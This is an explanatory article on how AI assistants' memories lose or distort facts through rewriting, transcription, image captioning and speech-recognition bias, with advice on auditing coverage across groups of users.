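A correct answer does not prove that the memory is correct. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes a benchmark with cases in which the memory holds outdated or contradictory notes, but a strong model works out the correct answer from the fragments it retrieves. Tests that grade only answers would pass such a memory, and its errors could surface later, with a weaker model or a harder question. A model can also choose wrongly when it has the right facts. In a test reported in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026), two models extracted all three facts they needed in all 64 cases, but one chose correctly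 in only 48 cases and the other in 49. When a fixed rule made the choice from the facts each model had extracted, the choice was correct in every case.

### What repeated rewriting does

A fact that makes it into the notes can still be lost each time a model consolidates them. Suppose a model rewrites the notes daily, working only from the previous version. If each rewrite keeps 95% of the facts, about 36% of the original facts remain after 20 days (0.95²⁰). If each keeps 99%, about 82% remain.

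This calculation shows how small losses can add up, but it isn't a forecast for any product. A rewrite that goes back to the conversations can restore what the last version dropped. OpenAI describes dreaming as a process that refers to the chat history, so ChatGPT's losses don't necessarily build up this way. Some facts will also be more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them are never lost and the other half have a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite. On average, 95% of the facts still remain after the first rewrite, but only 56% remain after 20, mostly from the safe half. Marta can find out which pattern fits her assistant's memory by copying the memory page once a week and checking the same 50 facts each time.

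A single rewrite can also erase most of an assistant's memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this, which it calls context collapse, in an AI agent that was learning to carry out tasks in apps such as email. The agent kept notes on what worked, and a model rewrote them in full after each task. After 60 steps the notes ran to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes.

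This resembles what happened to Barış, who asked ChatGPT to merge his memories and lost them, though it is only one episode and the notes held working methods rather than facts about a person. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by storing separate items. A model proposes additions or changes to individual items, and ordinary software merges them, so no single step can wipe out the other items. Claude's topic files seem safer than its old single summary for a similar reason, since a bad rewrite of one topic should leave the others intact.

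There is also good evidence that notes gradually become less useful for agents that learn from experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports experiments with agents doing simulated housework, science tasks and online shopping. As the agents kept condensing their experience, the notes helped for a while or levelled off, then became less useful, and some agents ended up performing worse than they would have without a memory. One cause was that the model grouped episodes that had little in common and drew a general lesson from them.

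Rewriting also changes the facts that survive. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) follows notes through several rounds of extraction and consolidation. Errors about when an event happened, and about whether something was planned, uncertain or done, became more common from round to round. Other conditions also varied between the rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger with each rewrite until the assistant acts against what the user wants. "I'd rather not fly if the train is easy" might become "Prefers trains" and then "Doesn't fly". Each note is still about travel, so Marta would miss the change if she checked only the topic.

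### Which details go first

Details of events that happen only once are especially likely to be lost. *Use and Disuse* (2026) traces two notes kept by an agent in a simulated house. A lesson about desk lamps gained support from later tasks and survived. A note about moving a remote control included the destination at first, then became an item in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost all its details. A survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), calls the general problem "information smoothing", in which a model loses exceptions and unusual events as it looks for patterns.

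In some systems this is deliberate. *H-Mem* (2026) prints the instructions for its consolidating model, which allow it to write a long-term memory only if at least two separate sources support it. Everything else stays unmerged at a lower level of the store. The rule helps keep the model from inferring a user's personality from one remark, but it also excludes important facts that the user mentions only once. Under a rule like this, Marta's fondness for short emails could become a long-term memory, but her coeliac disease could not, because she mentioned it to Claude only once.

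Signs that a situation is temporary also disappear. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models pairs of statements that differed only in the verb, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "am working" to "works" ("The user works at Corvida") but kept the verb form of the other statement. No model made only the opposite change in any pair. In two tests of 128 notes each, Mem0 dropped "at the moment" 104 times and "for now" 91 times, and in most cases only a date remained.

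The losses were smaller for statements from existing collections of chats, where each model flattened 5 to 9 of the 27 to 29 statements of this type. Telling the model to preserve tense fixed the problem in some models and made it worse in others, so a user can't rely on that instruction. In an audit, the reference list should keep the words "for now" in "staying with my brother for now". If the memory has only "Lives with brother", Marta should mark the fact as changed.

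Hedges were preserved even less well in a small test. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and LangMem, another tool for developers, tentative remarks about a colleague's promotion. Both tools turned the remarks into flat statements in all ten trials, while a system that stored the original words never did. When the facts changed, both tools updated their notes if a later message in the same session corrected the remarks. If the correction never reached them, they kept the confident version, with nothing to mark it as out of date.

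The evidence on other details is thinner. An's review of failed extractions found that the model sometimes missed or reversed negative preferences, such as not wanting something, and often skipped dates mentioned in passing, such as "last Tuesday". The review doesn't give a rate for either. Reasons are probably lost too, because a note can be accurate without one, but these experiments don't measure how often. Marta could measure this by marking every "because" in the conversations she reads and counting how many reach the memory.

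### Updates that erase history

A correct update can still remove information. In OpenAI's Singapore example, the updated note keeps the trip and its date, but many updates replace the old value. In the extraction method that Yuan and colleagues tested, a model compares each new fact with similar stored facts and can mark it as superseding one of them. If Marta's assistant replaces the old date of her grant report with the 30th, it will plan her month correctly, but it can't help her explain to the funder how late the report is.

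*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can handle such changes, including requests to forget something and questions about earlier states. Models that read the full conversation were notably weak at putting a series of past states in order, even when they handled single changes well. Keeping the text therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant can reconstruct the history. Some designs try to make reconstruction easier. Kfir and Kfir note that Zep, a memory system that stores facts as a network, marks an outdated fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it.

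Keeping old facts brings its own risk, which is that the assistant will use them. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated months of conversation for ten invented professionals. In the longest version, each user's history contained about 1,170 changes to the memory, and more than a third were updates or deletions. The models and memory systems often relied on facts that the user had since withdrawn. The researchers' score penalizes this:

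score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that appear in the answer, and F is the share of outdated facts that the answer correctly leaves out. λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. If there are three current facts and one outdated fact, and the answer uses all four, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75, whereas an ordinary recall score would be 1.

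Marta can account for this by marking each fact on her reference list as current or former. A former fact belongs on the list only if she will need the history. She will probably never need her old gym's opening hours, but a medicine that gave her a rash should stay in memory long after she stops taking it. For each former fact on the list, she should check that the memory includes it and makes clear that it is no longer current.

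### Moving to another system

Moving memories to another assistant adds at least one more rewrite. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that brings a user's memories from another assistant into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines Google's demonstration, in which the user copies a prompt into the old assistant and pastes its reply into Gemini. In that reply, the old assistant describes the text as "a durable synthesis" of the user's stored memories. Because the reply is the old assistant's account of its own notes, it can't restore anything those notes left out.

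The losses multiply again. If the old memory holds 66% of Marta's facts, the text she pastes from it includes 90% of those, and the new assistant saves 90% of the facts in that text, the new memory will hold about 53% of her facts. She can measure each loss by checking which of her 50 facts appear in the old memory, in the pasted text, and in the new memory a day later. Losses are easiest to fix in the pasted text, because she can read it and add missing facts before she gives it to the new assistant.

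Some moves happen without the user doing anything. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of separate facts with a prose profile. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as coherent and divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. A missing item is fairly easy to spot in a list, especially for the person who wrote the item. But a paragraph about Marta's work can read smoothly with half the facts gone, so she would have to check it against her list line by line.

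## Checking for speech, images and life off the screen

Marta took all 50 facts in her ChatGPT audit from conversation logs, so each was already in text. That kind of audit can't detect information that was lost before the conversation became text.

Suppose a woman tells a meeting that her co-author will be away all December, and sighs because she will have to finish the report alone. Speech recognition usually turns the audio into a transcript before a model writes any notes, so the sigh is lost before the model starts. The transcript may also credit a remark to the wrong person or contain misheard words, which are more common for some speakers than for others. Once the audio is deleted, nobody can go back and listen.

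A photograph goes through similar steps. Suppose Marta shows ChatGPT a picture of her iron tablets. The model can read the label while answering, but the memory entry may be just "Takes an iron supplement", without the strength or brand. The picture may still be in the chat, but a text search will find it only if she or ChatGPT wrote something relevant nearby.

| Kind of material | What usually reaches the text | What drops out | What Marta can do |
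|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and pauses | The words | Sarcasm, hesitation, how much she minded | Say it outright: "I'm dreading this" |
| Voices and background sound | Speaker names, if the system labels them | Who said what; an alarm or a crying baby | Check that each remark has the right speaker |
| Pictures | A general description | Small print, exact colours, which of two similar objects it was | Type the detail she will need |
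| Video | The speech, perhaps a few frames | How someone moved, and in what order | Describe the step that matters |
| Gesture and posture | Nothing, unless someone comments | A wince, or the object she pointed at | Name the object |
| Place | Places that someone names | Where she was when she spoke | Add the place to the request |
| Touch, taste and smell | Descriptions only | How stiff, heavy or hot something was | Describe it, or give a measurement |
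| Events she never mentions | Nothing | The whole event, such as her father's move | Go through her diary or calendar |

### How much a voice adds

*VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) opens with the example of a user who says "That was an okay restaurant" in a flat voice that trails off into a sigh. Weeks later, an assistant that kept only the transcript would report that the user found the place okay. The benchmark has 316 questions about conversations in which the delivery changes the meaning. Eight models answered 6% to 15% of the questions correctly from the transcript alone, and 20% to 56% when the transcript included written stage directions, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence".

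The transcript scores are low by design, because the researchers rewrote or discarded questions that a model could answer from the words alone. The scores therefore don't show how often tone matters in ordinary talk. The improvement is better evidence, since the conversations and questions stayed the same. But in a separate run, random emotion labels also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score, from 16% to 22%, so a little of the gain may come from alerting the model that mood matters.

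The result suggests that an assistant could preserve much of a speaker's tone by adding a few words to its transcript. But it would also make mistakes. If a speaker's voice is flat because they are tired, the note "Disliked the restaurant" would be worse than no note.

Keeping the sound itself is the other option, and current models don't make good use of it. In *VoxMem* (2026), Sethu, Holden and colleagues tested 15 models that accept audio directly. They synthesized 177 hours of short conversations, gave each speaker a fixed voice, and mixed in sounds such as traffic and alarms. The five proprietary models had these average scores on histories of about ten minutes:

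| What the question was about | Correct |
|---|---|
| What someone said | 56% |
| Who said it | 33% |
| What was audible in the background | 22% |
| How someone said it | 20% |

To check that the last three kinds of question needed the sound, the researchers gave one model perfect transcripts instead of recordings. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 46% to 4%, while its accuracy on questions about the words fell only from 76% to 71%. Transcripts remove the evidence needed for such questions, and the model often fails to use that evidence even when it has the recording. With the longest histories, about 20 minutes, nearly half of the wrong answers about speakers came from linking a voice to the wrong remark. An assistant that made this mistake in Marta's meeting could record that the wrong colleague will be away in December.

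Memory systems built for sound do better than ones built for text. *VoiceMem* (2026) includes a test with 53 hours of dialogue. On the test's three categories that depend on sound, the text-based memories scored between 3 and 27, and the audio memory scored between 45 and 54. The audio memory's developers also built the test, so the size of the gap needs confirming, though it is not surprising that the audio memory scored higher.

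In *Vox-Infinity* (2026), models recovered exact details such as phone numbers and train identifiers more reliably from transcripts than from long recordings. But on questions about tone, one of the models scored 40.3% with the audio history and 30.0% with the transcripts. A system that needs both exact details and tone would have to keep both records.

### What a caption misses

Many well-known memory tests can't detect the loss of pictures. The conversations in LoCoMo include shared images, but its question-answering test replaced them with captions, according to the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026). The LoCoMo scores that An and Yuan and colleagues reported therefore don't measure how well a system remembers a photograph. *Mem-Gallery* (2026) likewise supplies captions to the text-only memories it tests. This makes the comparison fair, but it overstates how well those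 systems would work in a product that doesn't write captions.

In *MemEye*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured what a good caption leaves out of an image. They wrote 371 questions about 438 images from settings such as home renovation, health care and card games, and removed those that a model could answer from the dialogue or a very short caption. Seven memory methods then worked from detailed captions written by GPT-5.2, and six worked from the original images.

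The captions were good enough for questions about the general scene. On questions about a single fact that depended on colour, texture or small print, the best caption-based method scored 0.39 out of 1, and the best image-based methods scored 0.64. On questions about which of several similar people or objects had appeared, the scores were 0.45 and 0.66. The assistant's memory may therefore correctly record that Marta photographed some tablets but not identify which ones.

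Images lost much of their advantage when a later picture replaced an earlier one. The image-based methods often retrieved an outdated picture of the right subject, whereas text made changes easier to track. If Marta's doctor doubles her dose and she photographs the new packet, an assistant with both pictures could easily read her the old strength.

*MemLens* (2026) is a benchmark of 789 questions about long conversations that mix text and pictures. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) reports that 80.4% of the questions relied on an image, and that two leading models scored below 2% on these when the benchmark's developers removed the relevant images. But the developers chose questions that need pictures, and nobody has measured what share of an ordinary user's requests do.

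Systems also differ in how they find a stored picture. *V-Mem* (2026) compares memories that index an image only by its caption with one that also keeps an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the image itself. A caption-only memory can't find "the photo with the blue bicycle" if the caption mentions only the street.

### What happens to speech in a doctor's office

The best measurements of how accurately AI turns speech into notes come from medicine. AI scribes draft a clinician's notes from the audio of a consultation, and researchers can compare the draft with the recording. Several studies count omissions separately from invented details.

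*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five digital scribes on recordings of 14 simulated visits. On average, 26% of the key details were wrong or missing from the notes. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

Mishearing explains only a small share of the errors in the notes. The four scribes that produced transcripts made about 14 potentially important errors per transcript, but only a fifth of those, or roughly three, affected the note. The notes from all five scribes averaged about 16 errors each. Most of these evidently arose when a model turned the transcript into a note, as in An's experiment with typed conversations.

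| Study | What reviewers checked | Compared with | Omissions | Inventions and other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Notes from 14 simulated visits | A list of key details | 76% of errors | 24% of errors, including half-right entries |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | The physician's own judgement | In 18% of notes | Inventions in 11.5% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from 142 consultations | The transcript | In 15% of notes; 23% of errors | 29% of errors were additions, 33% wrong statements |

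The last study looks like an outlier. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran mostly simulated consultations through three commercial scribes, had AI models look for errors, and kept only the errors that survived a second, adversarial review by other AI calls. They then repeated part of the review, changing only the instructions. The review upheld 9% of the candidate errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Differences in reviewing could therefore account for most of the disagreement about omissions, and the scribes may leave out similar amounts.

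Fox and colleagues' per-note figure of 15% is close to the 18% that Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The agreement may be partly luck, because Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether a draft left out anything they would have written themselves. A physician could answer yes because the draft omitted a rash that nobody had mentioned aloud. Physicians also typically answered about four hours after the visit, without the recording.

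Scribes also add things that nobody said. In Fox and colleagues' study, two of the three scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had examined the patient. The equivalent in an assistant's memory of a user would be a note that describes, as fact, a face or a room the assistant never saw.

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, distinguished information a model left out from information that was missing from the transcript. They split therapists' notes from 45 rehabilitation sessions into 862 claims and had five AI models vote on whether the session's transcript supported each one. The transcripts didn't support 475 of the claims (55%). Therapists had watched how a patient walked, or felt how much help the patient needed to stand, and had no reason to say so aloud.

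One of the note-writing models recovered 64% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17% of the others. Combining the two groups would give about 38%, which greatly understates how well the model captured what was in the transcript. Marta lists untold events separately for the same reason. The researchers then gave each model a checklist of concepts that its draft had missed, and the models recovered another 5 to 10 percentage points of the supported claims and at most about 2 points of the rest.

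A camera can recover some of what nobody says. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), Menz, Scarfo and colleagues had pharmacists wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses while they interviewed simulated patients about their medicines. An AI scribe then filled in 2,160 fields, first from the video with sound and then from the sound alone.

| | Sound only | Video and sound |
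|---|---|---|
| Fields left out | 358 | 10 |
| Fields filled in wrongly | 52 | 36 |
| Strength and form of the medicine correct | 28% | 97% |
| Reason for taking it correct | 99% | 99% |

People say what a medicine is for, but they show its strength by holding up the box. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the boxes were present in every interview and the researchers had refined their instructions using video. The difference in wrong entries was small enough to be due to chance.

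Better equipment won't fix every gap, because AI scribes also miss useful information in the recordings they have. According to NEJM Clinician, a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and several clinicians write notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes were better and that the AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness.

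*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion to Fox and colleagues' study, finds that models are poor at noticing that something is absent from a note, and do better when asked about one fact at a time. If Marta wants an AI to check her meeting notes, she should go through her reference list one line at a time, asking, for example, whether the notes mention her co-author's absence, instead of asking "What's missing from these meeting notes?"

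### Recording everything

If notes lose so much, Marta might prefer a device that records the whole day. Microsoft's Recall comes fairly close for computer work by taking snapshots of the screen. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, and only if the user opts in.

But Recall also has large gaps. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that Recall records no audio or continuous video and stores no copy-protected material. It also skips private browsing in the main browsers. Recall might have kept the slides from Friday's meeting, but not what anyone said unless captions were on the screen. When its storage is full, it deletes the oldest snapshots first, so an audit of last year may find nothing.

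Recall's filter for sensitive information, which is on by default, makes some of the gaps hard to predict. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, Recall doesn't save a snapshot if it detects sensitive information in it, such as a card number. If Marta's train booking is open beside her card details, Recall doesn't save the booking either. A website she has excluded can still appear in a snapshot if another page embeds part of it, or as a name in her list of tabs.

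Wearable recorders cover the hours away from the screen, but their usefulness depends on what they keep. Bee, a wristband whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, transcribed its wearer's conversations but didn't save the audio, according to its privacy terms that summer, so it lost the sigh, as ChatGPT's meeting notes did. Camera glasses can capture the medicine box, but Menz and colleagues gave a model whole videos to study. A product that kept only a sentence about each scene would lose the small print again. Before buying such a device, Marta should find out whether it keeps the sound, the pictures, a transcript or only a summary, and for how long.

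Researchers tried recording whole lives long before language models could summarize them. In the late 1990s, the computer engineer Gordon Bell began putting his letters, papers and photographs into a digital archive, and he later added phone calls and the web pages he visited. This project at Microsoft Research was called MyLifeBits. Bell's colleagues in Cambridge built SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that took pictures when its sensors detected a change in light, temperature or movement.

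SenseCam recorded no sound, and because it faced outwards, it rarely photographed its wearer. A day's pictures of Marta's life would show her colleagues' faces, her steering wheel and her dinner, but not her expression when her brother rang about their father, or what he said.

Regularly reviewing SenseCam pictures with her husband helped a woman with severe amnesia recall events she would otherwise have forgotten. The evidence was weaker for people with ordinary memories. In *Beyond Total Capture* (2010), Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker pointed out that the pictures became much less effective at bringing back an experience within a few months, and that people seldom used large archives of their own lives. In one of Whittaker's studies, parents looked for photographs of important family events from a year or more before and failed to find almost 40% of them.

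Sellen and Whittaker argued that designers should work out what people need memory for and capture material for those purposes. Remembering to do something, for example, is different from reliving a holiday. A complete recording of Marta's November would contain her grant deadline but wouldn't remind her of it. Language models have weakened part of this critique, since they can search and summarize an archive too long for a person to review. The VoxMem scores suggest they can't yet do this reliably with sound, even over ten minutes.

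### Say it, show it, type it

Marta can test her assistant over three days with one fact she would like it to know, such as the code for her vacuum cleaner's dust bags. She should start with the method most likely to fail, because once the assistant has saved the code, she can't tell whether later methods work.

1. On Monday she uploads a photo in which the code is legible and asks how to fit the bag. She doesn't type the code.
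2. On Tuesday she mentions the code aloud in a voice conversation about cleaning.
3. On Wednesday she types it in a chat about shopping.

Before each new step, and again on Thursday, she checks the memory page. She then turns off the search of past chats, if she can, opens a new chat and asks which bags to buy. She should type this question even when she is testing speech, because a voice mode may not be able to use saved information. Google says Gemini's voice mode, Gemini Live, can't, although a user can ask in a text chat about an earlier Live conversation.

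If the spoken code is missing, the transcript in her chat history will usually show why. If the transcript has a wrong letter, speech recognition failed. If the transcript is correct, the assistant either didn't save the code or saved it but didn't find it.

This version can mislead Marta if the assistant updates its memory in the background. It might save Monday's photo on Tuesday night, and she would think it had learned the fact from speech. A slower version avoids the problem by using three similar facts, such as the codes for her dust bags, water filter and printer ink. She shows one, says one and types one, then asks for all three a week later. If she does this three times with new facts, changing the order, each method gets three attempts. Suppose the assistant remembers all three typed facts and none of the photographed ones. If the two methods worked equally well, the three remembered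 facts would all be typed ones only one time in 20.

Tone of voice needs a separate test because a user can't type it. She can say "The new office is fine" in a gloomy voice, then ask the assistant a week later what she thought of the office. If it answers that she found it fine, it has kept her words without the opinion her tone conveyed, and she will have to say outright that she hates the office.

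## Checking whose lives are recorded less well

If an assistant keeps 75% of the relevant facts for nine users out of ten and 40% for the tenth, its average coverage is 71.5%. The average doesn't show that some users get little more than half the coverage the others do. To find such a group, an auditor has to choose it in advance and count its facts separately. Historians and archivists have long studied groups with sparse records, and some of what they learned applies to a private assistant.

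### People missing from the record

Samip Mallick, the son of Indian immigrants, grew up in Michigan without learning any South Asian American history. In 2008 he and Michelle Caswell, then a librarian at the University of Chicago, started a digital archive on the subject because they had found no US archive that collected such material systematically. Plenty of material existed, going back at least to an 1883 letter in which Anandibai Joshee applied to a women's medical college. In *Seeing Yourself in History*, Caswell (2014) calls this kind of gap symbolic annihilation. Feminist media scholars developed the idea in the 1970s to describe what happens to marginalized groups when the media omit, grossly under-represent, malign or trivialize them.

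Caswell makes two points that an auditor can use. A record may be thin only because nobody made the subject a priority, as the letter shows. A group can also appear often in a record that portrays it unfairly. If every entry about Marta's father were about how much of her time he takes up, counting the entries would not reveal the problem.

However, the harm Caswell describes is mostly public. Mallick felt like a permanent foreigner because his country's shared history left out people like him. Marta doesn't read Claude's notes to find out whether she belongs. Some users are also safer when less is recorded about them. Worse answers for a whole group would be unfair, but "symbolic annihilation" is too strong a term for that.

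Choosing the right group can also be hard. Gabiola, Brilmyer and colleagues (2022) identify symbolic annihilation even within archives that communities made for themselves. An auditor who compares only men with women, for example, could miss a problem that affects older women.

Other scholars write about people known only from records that others made. In *Venus in Two Acts*, Hartman (2008) writes about two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. A court tried the captain for their murder in 1792 and acquitted him. The proceedings contain only a few lines about one of the girls, whom the crew called Venus. Hartman wanted to write a scene in which the girls comforted each other, but decided that she would be consoling herself. In her method, critical fabulation, she retells events from contested points of view and imagines what might have happened, but refuses to fill the gaps or supply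 an ending.

Fuentes (2016), in *Dispossessed Lives*, works from similar fragments about women in eighteenth-century Bridgetown, Barbados. In an interview with Owens in *Enslaved Women, Violence, and the Archive*, she discusses a court case whose surviving documents don't mention Black women. An enslaved boy accused of attempted murder had dressed as a Black woman, and Fuentes reasoned that the disguise worked because Black women were out at night without attracting notice. She calls this reading "along the bias grain", after the way linen stretches when cut diagonally.

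Marta can read her memory page in a similar way. "Keeps the first weekend of each month free" makes sense only if somebody expects her then, so she can check whether the page mentions that person. Hartman's restraint is useful too, because a model that knows little about a brother may invent plausible details when asked about him.

The comparison shouldn't go further, because slaveholders and courts made those records within a system of extreme violence. The women can never respond to them, whereas Marta's brother is alive and she can ring him and ask.

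### Comparing coverage between groups

No study has yet compared the memories of deployed assistants across groups of users, whether by gender, age, ethnicity, language or disability. Zannettou et al. and Garimella both counted existing entries, so their counts can't show whose facts were missing.

Comparing the number of entries would be easy but misleading. Suppose users in one group average 60 entries each, and users in another average 30. Any of the last three rows below could explain the difference.

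| Situation | Chats a year | Facts worth keeping per chat | Share kept | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200 | 0.5 | 60% | 60 |
| Less use | 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 30 |
| Less disclosure | 200 | 0.25 | 60% | 30 |
| Worse extraction | 200 | 0.5 | 30% | 30 |

Coverage of what users said drops only in the last row, so only that row is evidence of poor note-taking. But one cause can lead to another. If a voice assistant keeps mishearing people, they may talk to it less, and an auditor would then find less use even though the original fault was in the speech recognition.

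To compare coverage, the auditor needs a reference list from each of several people in both groups. A rough formula for the number of people per group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the coverage expected in the two groups, and m is the number of facts on each person's list. The symbol ρ measures how alike the results are for facts from the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.

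If coverage is 75% in one group and 60% in the other, each person lists 40 facts, and ρ is 0.1, the auditor needs about 19 people per group to detect the gap. With ten facts each, she needs 29, so recruiting ten more people per group is better than asking everyone for four times as many facts. To detect a smaller gap, such as 70% against 65%, she needs about 170 people per group, even with 40 facts each. Marta and Jonas can compare their memories, but two people are too few to show how an assistant treats women and men.

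She also has to check what else differs between the groups. In a well-known collection of African American speech, for example, recording quality as well as dialect affects the measured racial gap (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024, *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*).

When a memory audit finds a gap in coverage between two groups, the cause might be how people enter their facts. Suppose an assistant keeps 75% of typed facts and 50% of spoken ones, whoever supplies them. A group that types 80% of its facts gets 70% coverage, and a group that speaks 80% of them gets 55%. The 15-point gap disappears when the auditor compares only typed facts or only spoken ones. She should report both the overall gap and the comparison within each entry method, because the assistant still remembers less about the second group, and better speech recognition would help that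 group most.

### Accent, dialect and impaired speech

Researchers have measured differences between groups far more thoroughly in speech recognition than in any later step. They usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 transcription systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. Each set compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English. Most other accents would show smaller gaps, since these were the worst cases. But the gap shrank reliably over the four years in only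 two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again in the latest releases, so users can't assume that the next update will fix the problem.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognition models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary couldn't explain the results. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

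That difference could matter a good deal for an assistant's memory. Suppose a fact depends on four words, and the system gets each one wrong independently at those rates. At least one would be wrong about 30% of the time for a Black speaker and 11% for a white speaker. Fewer facts are probably lost in practice, because errors tend to cluster and a model can often infer the right word from context.

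Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model tested, yet the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers. An older model had the smallest relative gap across ethnic groups, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio. Auditors should do the same with omission rates, because rates of 10% and 5% have the same five-point gap as rates of 50% and 45%, but mean that far less is missing.

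Some of the differences that researchers expected did not appear:

- Models with a large language model built in did not have wider racial gaps than the earlier generation, although Ginjala and colleagues had suspected that they might.
- For Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's largest model in the test, the error rates for Black speakers (10.3%) and white speakers (9.4%) were too close to establish a difference.
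- *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports similar error rates for men and women in three collections of recordings.

Gender sometimes matters, however. On recordings of identical sentences, one model's error rate was 2.4 times as high for one gender as for the other.

Some features of a dialect affect speech recognition differently from others. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) analysed 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Shortening a consonant cluster at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected that word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. In an assistant's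 memory, an error in a single word can do more damage than errors spread across an utterance if that word is the name of a medicine.

Transcription software can also add words the speaker didn't say, which could create a false entry in the memory rather than the gap left by a dropped word. Added words made up about half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian-accented English. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

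Differences within a group can be larger than those between groups. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the muscles used in speech. The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service's rate was above 51% for severe dysarthria. The recordings came from only eight speakers, two with mild dysarthria and four with severe, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a single average for all users with dysarthria would describe almost none of them accurately. Mei, Choi and colleagues, in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, also warn that standard audits can hide harm to people with aphasia, a language disorder.

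The evidence on cognitive impairment is less clear. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which error rates ranged from 15% to 34% for unimpaired older adults and from 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia.

Errors in a transcript can distort the output of a model that later uses it. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to rate how well tutors talked with students. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but not when it used machine transcripts. Training the speech recognizer on Black speech partly fixed the problem. However, Anderson and colleagues' tests of medical scribes showed that many transcript errors are harmless.

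### Languages other than English

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all, which leaves speakers of those languages without even a bad transcript. Word error rates miss this failure because there is no output to score. An auditor who compares coverage by language should therefore count people who couldn't use the voice feature instead of dropping them from the sample.

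The evidence on typed text is indirect. *BabelArena* (2026) describes tests of five leading models on the same tasks in 23 languages. In languages with less training data, a larger share of the failures came from using tools wrongly or losing track of the steps. When a task required output in a fixed format, the models were more likely to switch languages, usually to English. These were not memory tasks, but an assistant can also have to call a tool and fill in a fixed format to save a memory, so the same failures could plausibly occur there.

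Many memory tests can't show whether an assistant's memory works less well in some languages. The 22 datasets in *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for finding stored memories, are all in English. Researchers have started to build tests for other languages, including *RUMBA* (2026) for Russian and *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) for retrieval in several languages.

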